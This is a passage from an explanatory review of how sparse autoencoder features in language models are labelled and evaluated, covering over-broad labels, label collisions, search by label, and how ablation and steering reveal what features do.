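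Tian and colleagues describe one known cause, feature absorption. If a dictionary has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the SAE can keep its activations sparser by using only the algebra feature on texts about algebra. The mathematics feature then doesn't activate on those texts, an exception that its examples don't show. Larger dictionaries have more room for such specific features, and average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million.

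These averages probably make the features look better than they are, because the study excluded rare features and those that stopped firing when the researchers shortened their examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries.

In early trials, Tian and colleagues gave the language model the feature's automated label along with the examples. The texts it wrote were less likely to activate the feature than texts written from the examples alone. After reading some of them, the researchers concluded that the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise. They give no figures for this, but such direct comparisons are rare.

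### Close counterexamples

Random texts seldom expose a label that is too broad, so Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. They report that automated labels tend to be too broad, and that this stricter test exposes biases in existing labelling methods.

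The opposite kind of counterexample is a text that activates the feature even though the label excludes it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, looked for these among features that seemed to track reasoning. A feature that responds only to words like "therefore" can seem to track reasoning, because such words are common in it. Inserting a few tokens into text that contained no reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features. Other features stopped activating when the researchers reworded a piece of reasoning without changing its meaning. A label like "step-by-step reasoning" would wrongly predict no activation in the first case and activation in the second.

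A sensible label can fail completely on new text, as happened with feature 31936 from a dictionary for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 had labelled the feature "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s.'" In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a text to fit that label. The feature's activity was zero on the resulting sentence, in which an analyst "checks" some figures and "signs" a report. Their own system's label was about film titles that include the word "Hates". A text written from that label listed three invented films, including *She Hates Paris*, and the feature's activity reached 12.44, compared with a maximum of 2.97 in Neuronpedia's records.

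"Hates" is a third-person singular verb ending in "-s", so GPT-5's label correctly describes the word's grammar, but the label also covers thousands of other verbs. If most of a feature's examples contain "Hates", a labelling model cannot determine from them whether the feature responds to the verb form, the word or the kind of title.

The second label isn't fully established either. The successful text contained "Hates" three times, always in a film title, so we can't tell from it whether the films matter. Testing "She hates the rain" and a film called *She Loves Paris* would help separate the effect of the word from that of the title. The label also refers to "provocative or humorous themes", which nobody has tested separately.

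### How far revision helps

Failures like these are less damaging if people treat a label as a hypothesis and revise it when a prediction based on it is wrong. Several teams have automated this process.

Han and colleagues give GPT-5 ten activating examples and have it propose several hypotheses about the feature. For each hypothesis, GPT-5 writes a sentence that should activate the feature, and the system runs it through the model being studied and measures the feature's activity. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tries another sentence. This process narrowed one label from "n't" to "can't". It also narrowed a label about synchronizing parallel parts of a program. That feature fired on locks in Python, C++ and Java code but not on a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door.

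The revised labels scored higher on average than labels GPT-5 had written in one pass, across 10 features from each of four layers in three models. The main measure, generative accuracy, is the share of texts written from the label that activate the feature to at least half the level of its strongest example. Averaged over the 12 layers, it was 0.30 for the one-pass labels and 0.59 for the revised ones. The gain in each layer ranged from 29% to 458%, but the largest was in a layer that started at only 0.12 and rose to 0.67. The average simulation score rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71.

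Generative accuracy detects only labels that are too broad, so a label can score well if it names one reliable trigger and omits everything else that activates the feature. The simulation score also penalises these omissions. Revision seems to have made the labels much better at naming something that activates the feature, but only slightly better at covering everything that does.

He and colleagues use the same kind of feedback to train a labelling model, SAEExplainer. The model first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels from the features' decoder directions. It then writes six candidate labels per feature, and another model writes four texts from each. Training favours the label whose texts produce the highest activity over one whose texts produce clearly less. After two rounds, generative accuracy for the Llama layer with the "Hates" feature was 58%, against 34% for Neuronpedia's default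 labels.

Much of that gain did not require feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels for the same layer, written in one pass, reached 56%. Across the six layers studied, SAEExplainer beat the best of the other methods by 3 to 9 percentage points. Its best result was only 58%, so at least four in ten texts written from its labels failed to activate the feature strongly.

The team also found that searching for high activity can make labels narrower. When the system chose among ten candidates instead of two, generative accuracy rose, but the labels became worse at predicting how the feature affects the model's output.

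The best evidence for revised labels comes from a small test with people. For each of 50 features, three annotators read a label and two similar texts, then chose which one activated the feature. Guessing would give 25 correct answers. The annotators averaged 31 with Neuronpedia's default labels, 37.3 with GPT-5's, 40.7 with Claude's and 43.7 with SAEExplainer's. A good label can therefore help people recognise new instances even when the alternative is similar. The default labels, which come from the older model GPT-4o mini, helped only a little.

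The 2025 paper by Ma and colleagues also reports that refining labels step by step improves them, and it presents a structured format that can list several components of a feature.

Revising a label takes far more work than writing it once. Each round of Han and colleagues' procedure uses about 26,500 tokens per feature, so one round for a million features would take about 26.5 billion. Revision also corrects only the errors someone thinks to test for. If every test sentence is in English, the test won't reveal that a feature doesn't activate on Serbian Cyrillic. Karne suggests choosing activating examples from several languages, or flagging features that respond differently to translations of the same sentence, but has not yet tested either idea.

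## Can a label single out one feature among many similar ones?

Revision can make a label fit its own feature better, but the same words may fit other features equally well. "Plural nouns" could perfectly describe a feature that fires on every plural noun and nothing else, but there could be a dozen such features. A reader looking for a particular one would need something besides the label. This matters even to people who only want labels to work as an index.

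### One label on 101 features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) traced how the language models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M carry out a few simple tasks, and labeled the SAE features involved by hand. Descriptive collision, where several different features carry the same label, is common in their public collection. Its 722 features have only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features share a label with at least one other feature, and 101 of them are labeled "plural nouns".

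Information theory offers a way to measure how ambiguous the labels are. One bit is the amount of information that cuts the number of candidates in half, so picking one feature out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If $n_e$ features carry the label $e$, the label narrows $N$ candidates down to $n_e$, which supplies $\log_2(N/n_e)$ bits. The average over all the features is

$$H = \sum_e \frac{n_e}{N}\,\log_2\frac{N}{n_e}$$

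Suppose two of four features are labelled "plural nouns", one "verbs" and one "names". Picking out one of the four takes 2 bits. "Verbs" and "names" each provide both bits, but "plural nouns" provides only 1 because two features share it, so the average per feature is (1 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 1.5 bits.

Identifying one of the 722 features in the real collection takes 9.50 bits. The labels provide 6.65 bits on average, or 70%, and the missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. The label "plural nouns" provides only log₂(722/101), or 2.84 bits, because it leaves 101 candidates. This label accounts for about a third of the average shortfall.

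The published counts for the two models are 470 and 277 features with one duplicate, which gives a total of 746 rather than 722. The difference hardly affects the calculation, since picking out one of 746 features takes 9.54 bits.

Identifying a feature takes more information in a larger dictionary. It takes 14 bits to identify one of 16,384 features and almost 20 to identify one of a million. If labels still supplied 6.65 bits, a typical label would leave about 160 candidates in the smaller dictionary and 10,000 in the larger one. Labels would probably supply more than 6.65 bits, because a dictionary with more varied features should also get more varied labels.

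A thousand common words can form a million two-word strings, enough to give every feature in a large dictionary its own label. But most of those strings don't describe anything, and people who label features tend to reuse the same familiar phrases.

The calculation measures only whether a label identifies a feature. Adding the feature's number to each "plural nouns" label would remove all 101 collisions without explaining anything about the features.

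### How much the choice of features explains

Marks and colleagues looked for circuits, the sets of features that most affect a model's output on a particular task, so they did not choose their features to be representative. Four of the tasks involved making a verb agree with its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". Others were telling professors' biographies from nurses', continuing a numbered sequence and predicting the word "to".

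A model must track whether a subject is plural to make the verb agree with it, so a collection built around that task was bound to contain many features for plural nouns. The circuits for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("near the cars") and across a relative clause ("that the managers like") also share more than 85% of their features. The same count on randomly drawn features would probably find fewer repeats, though this collection can't be used to estimate how many fewer.

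The labels also had a limited purpose. The *Sparse Feature Circuits* code repository uses them mainly for drawing diagrams, and the paper's summary diagrams group features under headings such as "noun number detectors". For this, it helps if features with the same role have the same label. Marks and colleagues caution that labels may vary with the annotator and the task.

When the researchers wanted to distinguish similar features, adding a few words to the label was enough. One Gemma feature fires on the tokens of a noun phrase whose main noun is plural, but not on those of a singular phrase inside it. In "the secretaries near the car", it should fire on "near" but not on "car". The researchers' label, "noun phrase number tracker", distinguishes it from a feature that fires only on the plural noun itself.

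The collection also pools two models and many layers. A researcher who finds a "plural nouns" feature usually knows its model and layer, and whether it comes from the layer's attention part, feed-forward part or output. The 101 features span 18 layers, so they come from at least 18 different places in the models. Gemma has dictionaries for three components per layer, and Pythia has 19 dictionaries in all, so there are at most 18 × 3 + 19 = 73 places. A place that has any "plural nouns" features therefore has between 1.4 and 5.6 of them on average, though some places could have many more.

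So most of the ambiguity in this label goes away once the reader knows where the feature is, but some must remain, because there are 101 features and only 73 places. The figure of 101 is a fair measure of the ambiguity for someone who reads only that "the model uses a plural nouns feature", but it exaggerates the problem for someone who has the feature's page open.

### Near-collisions in machine-written labels

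Language models write longer and more varied labels than people do, so their labels can overlap in meaning without being identical. Ronge and colleagues searched all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B for features with "coffee" in the label and found more than 150. Only three had exactly the same label, "references to coffee". Counting only identical labels would make nearly all the others seem distinct.

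The differences in the labels' wording turned out to mean little. Layer 18 alone had five coffee features, all from one dictionary, so a reader could not tell them apart by location. For each of the five labels, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or short phrases that should activate its feature in particular, such as "WiFi" and "Coffeehouse playlist" for the one about cafés. They then recorded how active each of the five features was on every item, relative to that feature's maximum.

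| Items chosen to fit this label | Most active feature |
|---|---|
| drinks, particularly wine and coffee | coffee-related experiences |
| coffee and related terms | coffee and related terms |
| coffee-related experiences | cafés and coffee culture |
| cafés and coffee culture | cafés and coffee culture |
| coffee and its cultural significance | coffee and related terms |

The label led to the right feature in two cases out of five, and random guessing would get one right on average. With so few features and only fifty items, the result is suggestive at best. Isolated words were also a poor test for the wine-and-coffee feature, which fires mostly on tokens that follow "cup of" or "drank" and is just as active on "cup of poison". But nobody could have known from its label that the feature depends on the preceding words.

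The three features with identical labels behave differently. The one in layer 29 responds to the token "coff", which also begins "coffin", and the three have different effects on the model's output.

He et al. measured near-collisions on a larger scale, for 2,000 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a collision when two features had very different decoder directions but nearly the same label, as measured by an embedding model. The collision rate was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for labels written by Claude and 3.7% for those written by SAEExplainer.

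Neuronpedia labels two of the features "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". SAEExplainer's labels mention HTML and CSS styling for one, and code that fills and migrates databases for the other. SAEExplainer's labels would be much easier to match to examples.

These rates are not comparable with the 82% for the hand-written labels, which counts exact repeats across many dictionaries. A low collision rate also doesn't guarantee good labels, since labels made of random words would almost never collide. But SAEExplainer's labels also had higher generative accuracy than Neuronpedia's, so at least part of the collision problem comes from careless labelling, and a better labelling model can reduce it.

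### Why detection scores miss collisions

A detection score cannot reveal that other features have the same label. The proof is short. The score depends only on the label, the test texts and the feature's recorded activity on them. For a feature $f$ with label $e$ and test texts $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the score is therefore some function

$$S(f, e) = g\big(e;\; x_1, \dots, x_k;\; a_f(x_1), \dots, a_f(x_k)\big)$$

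where $a_f(x)$ is the activity of $f$ on text $x$. The labels of other features do not appear anywhere in it. If someone gave every other feature in the dictionary the label $e$ as well, nothing on the right-hand side would change, so the score would stay the same. All 101 "plural nouns" features could have perfect scores. The same argument applies to fuzzing and simulation.

The proof is correct but narrower than it might seem. Suppose two features are both labeled "plural nouns", but one fires on plural animals and the other on plural tools. Ma and colleagues recommend testing labels on close counterexamples, which for the animal feature could be sentences about hammers and saws. These would lower the label's score even though the scorer has no information about the other feature.

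A discrimination score is a more direct remedy because it measures how well a label separates its feature from a chosen set of similar features. For example, a reader could see the label "plural nouns" with activating examples from four features, then choose which feature the label belongs to. If all four have that label, the reader can only guess and will be right a quarter of the time. A related proposal keeps the detection score but lowers it when other features share the label.

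The result depends heavily on which features are compared. They could be features that fire on many of the same texts, have similar labels or have similar decoder directions. The directory's label for feature 14949 would do well against a feature for garnishes and badly against the "permanent" feature. It is an open question whether different ways of choosing these features would rank labels in the same order.

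An accurate label can still get a low discrimination score. A model may represent the same thing in several layers, perhaps because later layers refine or pass on what earlier ones computed. If two features fire on exactly the same tokens, any accurate description of when they fire applies to both, and their shared label reflects a real overlap in the model. The two features may still affect the output differently, but only a label that described those effects could distinguish them.

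### Searching by label

An index can still be useful when several features share a label. A book's index lists every page that discusses coffee under one entry, which helps a reader who wants all of them. Similarly, someone who wants to remove a model's gender-related features needs the whole group, so it doesn't matter if twenty of them have the same label. For this purpose, the search needs high recall (the share of the relevant features it finds) and high precision (the share of its results that are relevant).

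The simplest way to search is to look for a word in the labels, as Ronge and colleagues did with "coffee", but this misses a feature whose label mentions only espresso. Searches by meaning, like Neuronpedia's, avoid this problem by using an embedding model to rank labels by their similarity to the query.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same method to analyse large collections of text. To group documents by tone, for example, their system keeps only the features whose labels are similar to the researcher's query. Their dictionary, from the company Goodfire, has 65,536 features, but only 61,521 have labels, so a search by label cannot find the other 4,015. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because Goodfire removed many harmful features, which are among those a safety researcher would be most likely to search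 for.

Good figures on recall and precision are scarce, but the coffee features give a rough estimate of precision for one word. Every feature with "coffee" in its label was active on at least one token in a list of coffee-related terms, so the search had perfect precision by this standard. The standard is very loose, since a feature labelled "words related to coffee" passed even though it responded only to "frappuccino" and "arabica". Recall is unknown because measuring it would require counting the features that respond to coffee but don't have "coffee" in their labels.

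Other searches, such as one for climate change, would do worse. One Llama feature with a label about "climate change and its impacts" is active on about 97% of all tokens. It would appear near the top of the results, but the person searching would learn nothing from it about how the model handles climate change.

Jiang and colleagues also tested labels in the other direction, from features to topics. They took sets of texts that differed in a known way, such as film descriptions from different genres, and found the five features whose frequency differed most between the sets. GPT-5 judged whether the labels matched the known difference, scoring 1 for a match, 0.5 for something related and 0 for neither. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones of writing. So the labels were usually at least related to the known difference, but not always in words that anyone would search for.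 For example, one of the top labels for texts in an organized tone was "Q/A transition points in educational content".

Even with accurate labels, finding a feature can take several attempts, partly because words can be ambiguous. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "interest", which could mean a bank rate, a hobby or attention. The researcher also has to choose which layer to search. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and the dictionaries used in *ConceptViz* have 16,384 features for each one, or about 426,000 in all. Picking out one feature takes 18.7 bits of information, and knowing its layer supplies 4.7 of them, but researchers often find the right layer by trial and error.

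Li and colleagues designed their tool with these difficulties in mind. It shows how well each layer's labels match a query, then lets the user browse the matching features, test them on new text and steer the model with them. If a feature does not respond as expected from its label, the tool is meant to offer others with similar activation patterns.

### Features that split or disappear

An index also needs stable things to point to, but the features in a dictionary depend partly on the size its makers choose. Ronge and colleagues recount an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. A dictionary of one million features had one feature for San Francisco, a dictionary of four million had two, and a dictionary of 34 million had eleven, a pattern called feature splitting.

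All three dictionaries describe the same activations of the same model, so it isn't obvious how many San Francisco features Claude "really" has. The label "San Francisco" picks out one feature in the smallest dictionary but fits eleven in the largest, which leaves about 3.5 bits of uncertainty about which feature is meant, for this topic alone. Finer labels could distinguish the eleven if each has a speciality we can describe. The five coffee features in layer 18 may be a case of splitting in which any specialities are hard to see.

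The features can also change when the dictionary size stays the same. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same model and data learned different features when only their random initial weights differed. In two dictionaries of 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features had a counterpart in the other dictionary.

Index numbers don't help here, because the order of the features is arbitrary. Feature 14949 in a new dictionary would be related to "forever" only by chance. With a label like "forever", the researcher can at least search the new dictionary, and should find the old feature's counterpart if it has one. If it has none, the search will still return the closest labels, and the researcher could easily mistake a different feature for the old one.

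## Does a label say what its feature does inside the model?

A label might fit only one feature, predict every token on which that feature fires, and still leave out what the feature does. Activating examples show when the encoder turns a feature on, but not how the feature's decoder column affects the output, so a labelling model given only these examples has no direct evidence of the feature's effect.

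*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on text about business and competition but makes words about war more likely. "Business competition" would be an accurate label for when the feature fires, but a reader would also need to know about the war words to guess that it helps the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

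### Changing a feature to see what it does

To find out what a feature does, researchers change its activity while the model runs. This also tests Freiesleben's condition about functional role. If $h$ is the activation, $d_i$ the decoder column of feature $i$ and $z_i$ its activity, the usual interventions replace $h$ with one of these:

$$\text{ablation: } h - z_i d_i \qquad \text{patching: } h + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i \qquad \text{steering: } h + c\,d_i$$

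Ablation removes the feature's contribution. Activation patching sets the feature's activity to $z_i'$, its value on a different input. Steering adds an amount $c$ that the researcher chooses, whether or not the feature was active. Suppose feature 14949 has activity 3 on one text and 10 on another. Ablating it on the first text subtracts three times its decoder column, and patching in its activity from the second adds seven times the column. Steering might add fifty times the column.

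Ablation can miss a feature's role if other features do the same job. *Many Are My Names* (2026), on the features behind chatbot personas, reports that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour researchers knew it was tied to. Steering can instead overstate a feature's role, because a strong push can produce activations that never occur in normal use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, therefore treats the effect of a controlled intervention as evidence about that intervention, and calls for further evidence before using it to explain what the model does without intervention.

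Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores are measured without intervening on the model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about models by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. The lowest level concerns what goes together, the next what happens if someone changes something, and the highest what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. A label's success at predicting when its feature fires on new text is evidence only at the lowest level, however high the score.

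### GPT-4's most confident labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested both what automated labels predict and what the labelled neurons do. They randomly sampled 300 of the about 1,700 GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL neurons that had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

In their "observational mode", they checked whether a neuron fired on everything its label covered and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those passages fitted the label. Neurons fired on only 64% of the items that fitted their labels (precision), and only 50% of the items they fired on fitted the labels (recall). For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" fired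 on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The labels' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still 0.56, while labels paired with random neurons scored zero. Counting any activity above zero as firing is also a demanding standard that may have lowered recall.

Among these 300 neurons, a higher simulation score did not go with a higher F1 score (the correlation was −0.1). Huang and colleagues explain this with the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test used five of the texts that activated the neuron most strongly and five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the five random texts have only about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake.

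The intervention mode uses activation patching. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". Suppose a neuron is labelled "years". The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's activity, and insert that value while the model processes the prompt about 2023. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to "2001". They ran such tests with prompts about converting miles to kilometres, comparing dates, changing the tense of a verb and naming capital cities.

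They patched groups of neurons as well as single ones, and chose the groups in three ways: by GPT-4's labels, by the correlation between a neuron's activity and the relevant words, or at random. Patching neurons chosen by label usually changed the answer about as often as patching random neurons. Labels about numbers did better than chance, but still much worse than correlation.

This failure is partly due to the neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer as it should, so even perfect labels could not have identified such a neuron. But in the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity correlated best with the relevant words accounted for 80% of that layer's causal effect, and the labels did not identify them. Selecting neurons by correlation had an advantage over using labels, though, because it used the neurons' activity on the test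 prompts.

### Labels written from a feature's effects

Huang and colleagues warn against extending their results directly to other models, and SAE features are a different kind of unit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels for 9,600 SAE features from three language models, along with 2,560 neurons. They also gave the labelling model evidence about a feature's effects. One source was the tokens that the feature's decoder column promotes, which take a single matrix multiplication to compute. Another was the tokens whose scores changed most when the researchers amplified the feature on random prompts.

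The researchers tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model containing it continued openings such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge model then chose which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

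These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, for features of the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer:

| Evidence behind the label | Input test passed | Output test passed |
|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 57% | 49% |
| Promoted or changed tokens | 53% | 55–57% |
| Examples and tokens | 67% | about 66% |

In the middle row, the input figure is for labels written from both lists of tokens, and the output figures are for labels written from each list alone. The bottom row gives the results for the best format on each test. Showing the labelling model all the evidence at once worked better for inputs, and joining separately written labels worked better for outputs.

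Labels from examples beat guessing on the output test, so knowing when a feature fires gives some idea of what it does. Labels written from promoted tokens had a built-in advantage on this test, since a model tends to write those tokens when someone amplifies the feature. The test was also fairly easy. Because the two alternatives were random, a judge could often succeed by recognising the topic, without knowing in which contexts the feature has its effect.

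Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels based on examples with labels based on promoted tokens, by hand, for 100 Gemma features. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the label from promoted tokens was a more general version of the one from examples, and in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. One feature's examples suggested political events and milestones, while its promoted tokens were about days, weeks and months. The sample included only features whose labels had passed both tests, so clear mismatches are probably more common in the whole dictionary.

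Evidence about a feature's outputs can also help find inputs that activate it. The team wrote prompts for 1,850 Gemma features that had never fired in Neuronpedia's sample, using the tokens each feature promotes and the labels based on those tokens. These prompts activated 576 of the features. A single promoted token placed after the start-of-text marker worked for 423 features, while a sentence written from a label worked for only 70. Most of the success therefore came from the token lists rather than the labels.

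Promoted tokens are less informative in early layers. *From Input to Output* (2026) points out that they often resemble the tokens that made the feature fire, so a label based on them may just describe the input again. Its remedy is to intervene on the feature in contexts where the feature already fires, then look for a label that connects an input context to an output pattern. For the war feature, the label could be "in text about business rivalry, promotes words for war".

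### Features that respond and features that promote

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the features most closely tied to particular input words are seldom the ones that have a clear effect on the output. They gave each feature an input score, which is the share of its top activating tokens that also appear among the 20 tokens it most promotes. The output score measures what happens when researchers amplify the feature strongly after the neutral opening "In my experience,":

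$$S_{\text{out}} = \left(1 - \frac{r'}{|V|}\right)p' - \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the best-placed promoted token before the change, $p'$ and $r'$ are the same figures afterwards, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. If amplification raises a promoted token's probability from almost zero to 0.8, making it the model's top choice, the score is about 0.8.

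Feature 9508 in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fires on words like "primary" and promotes them, which gives it an input score of 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model did not write "primary" but repeated "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. Someone given the label "the word 'primary'" would know when the feature fires but would probably expect the wrong word in the output. Conversely, feature 8827 in layer 22 promotes "hair", although none of its top activating tokens is among those it promotes. Amplifying it moderately made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

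In a sample of 6,800 features from two Gemma models, high input scores were typical of the first half of the layers and high output scores of the last third. Few features had both. This may help explain why Paulo and colleagues earlier found that labels with better input scores tended to do slightly worse on a score based on interventions.

Choosing features by output score improves steering. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with high scores, the average number of promoted tokens in a short steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. They also report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, but that compares their results with another team's published scores. In their own runs, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept scored about 1.07.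 The filtered averages leave out concepts whose features failed the filter.

Other papers also found that a feature's activity poorly predicts its effect. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) improved on the output score with another measure of how amplifying a feature changes the model's predictions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour does not give the best steering. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), the coefficients used to select features were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the features' actual steering effects, and they pointed in the wrong direction in 21% to 50% of cases.

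None of these selection methods needs a label. To compute the output score, a researcher steers the model with a feature once and measures the result, which shows whether the feature steers well. A researcher who wants to control a model can do this for every feature in a dictionary, and then needs words only to say which feature to use for which purpose.

### Roles in the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, study a feature's role from the weights, without running the model on any text. They compare the encoder weights with the model's table of input tokens to see which tokens should switch the feature on, and the decoder column with the output table to see which tokens the feature promotes. They also compare the decoder column with the next layer's attention heads, which move information between tokens.

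A feature counts as semantic here if the ten tokens it promotes most are similar in spelling, close together in the model's representation, and account for much of the feature's influence on the vocabulary. By this standard, 24.0% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B promote a coherent set of tokens, averaged over layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rises from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. Llama features that respond to a coherent set of input tokens are instead very common at first and almost absent after the first third of the network.

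The percentages depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer in each model, although the pattern across layers barely changed when they moved the cutoffs. The spelling requirement may also exclude features that promote words with related meanings but different roots. So the roughly three quarters of features that don't qualify may still be meaningful or affect the output.

Ablation confirmed that semantic features affect the scores of the tokens their weights promote. For Gemma 2 9B and Llama, Liu and Deng paired each semantic feature with a non-semantic one that fired at the same position and had a decoder column of matching length. In 88% to 100% of pairs, ablating the semantic feature had the larger effect on the score of its top token. The typical change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other feature. Even a change of 0.8 multiplies or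 divides a token's odds by more than two.

Other features mainly affect which tokens the model attends to. At each token, an attention head copies information from earlier tokens. Some features at the current token strongly change which earlier tokens the head attends to, while others make their own token more likely to be attended to later. Liu and Deng found both kinds at every depth, though each feature usually specialises in only a few heads. Ablating a feature of the first kind typically changed the head's attention at least 43 times as much as ablating a matched feature did. A feature can both direct attention and promote coherent tokens. A labelling model given only activating passages has no evidence about attention, so its label will not mention this role.

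Even a feature with a clear set of promoted tokens can have a misleading label. Feature 2250 in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B promotes "trusted" and "Trust", but also "distrust" and "mistrust". "Trust" would be a good label for the topic, but someone who amplified the feature to make a model more trusting might get suspicion instead. Anthropic researchers quoted by Ronge and colleagues had the same problem with discrimination features, which affected discrimination in the output without reliably increasing or decreasing it.

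### Steering Llama with labelled features

Ronge and colleagues reproduced Anthropic's steering results in simple cases on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 layers. Without steering, Llama completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. When they raised a coffee feature in layer 18 with a coefficient of 2, it answered "coffee" and described how to drink it. Lowering the same feature changed "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural" in a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. More abstract features also had the effects their labels suggested, such as one labelled as regret and mourning that turned cheerful openings into sad stories.

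In some other cases the label was wrong but the feature was consistent. Lowering a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" removed the word "exposure" from a passage about camera settings. Lowering the feature that fires on both "coffee" and "coffin" made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin" in a passage about a funeral. Both effects matched the words the feature fired on, and labels such as "the word 'exposure'" and "words beginning with 'coff'" would have predicted them.

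A better label may not have helped with the tennis feature in layer 16. With a coefficient of 1, the feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer. Only a coefficient of 2 produced tennis. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at a coefficient of 5 but hot tea at 6, and at 8 the model's grammar began to fail. When the researchers asked for an example of a bird and raised a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics", the model's answer changed from a hummingbird to an American robin and remained a robin at every strength they tried.

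Steering also worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and to change little in late ones. This seems to conflict with the finding that features with strong effects on the output are concentrated in late layers. But the studies used different models, and Arad and colleagues measured how a single very strong intervention changed the next token, while Ronge and colleagues read whole passages generated at more moderate steering strengths.

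Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and mostly show one output per setting. The examples demonstrate that a sensible label can lead to a wrong prediction about steering, but not how often this happens.

### When the effect changes with strength

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a feature whose effect was the opposite of what its label suggests. In the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the feature was most active in passages where the model disclaims human qualities because it is an AI, so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Raising the feature made them rarer, and at the highest strength there were none. At half that strength, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of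 those answers were fully coherent.

The researchers got a cleaner result when they lowered a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B. The model stopped giving disclaimers and began to speak as "we", and the text remained coherent. They conclude that a label from top examples can describe one range of a feature's activity rather than its causal role. Such cases may be rare or hard to detect. A search of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch, because most of the text was already incoherent at the strengths where its style changed.

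The same study found an effect that appeared only when the researchers suppressed its three Qwen features together. The features had the labels "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When the researchers suppressed all three, the sentences stayed grammatical, but placeholder words replaced the ingredients and tools. A strict check found placeholders in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed the activation equally far in random directions. Nobody could have predicted this from the labels, which have nothing to do with cooking or cars.

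A feature's effect can also depend on context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring how similar a feature's downstream effects are from one context to another. If the effects have little in common, no short description of them will be right in every context.

### Texas, California and the label

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) provides the best case for labels. In its Dallas experiment, swapping Texas features for California ones changed Claude's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

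The researchers found these features with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influence which others on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method. Researchers first train a replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks, built from features that are easier to interpret. The replacement for Claude had 30 million features. They run the replacement on the prompt with the original model's attention patterns, and add error terms to make up any difference from the original model. They then calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and remove the weak connections. People read examples that activate the remaining features, label the features, and group those with similar meanings and roles.

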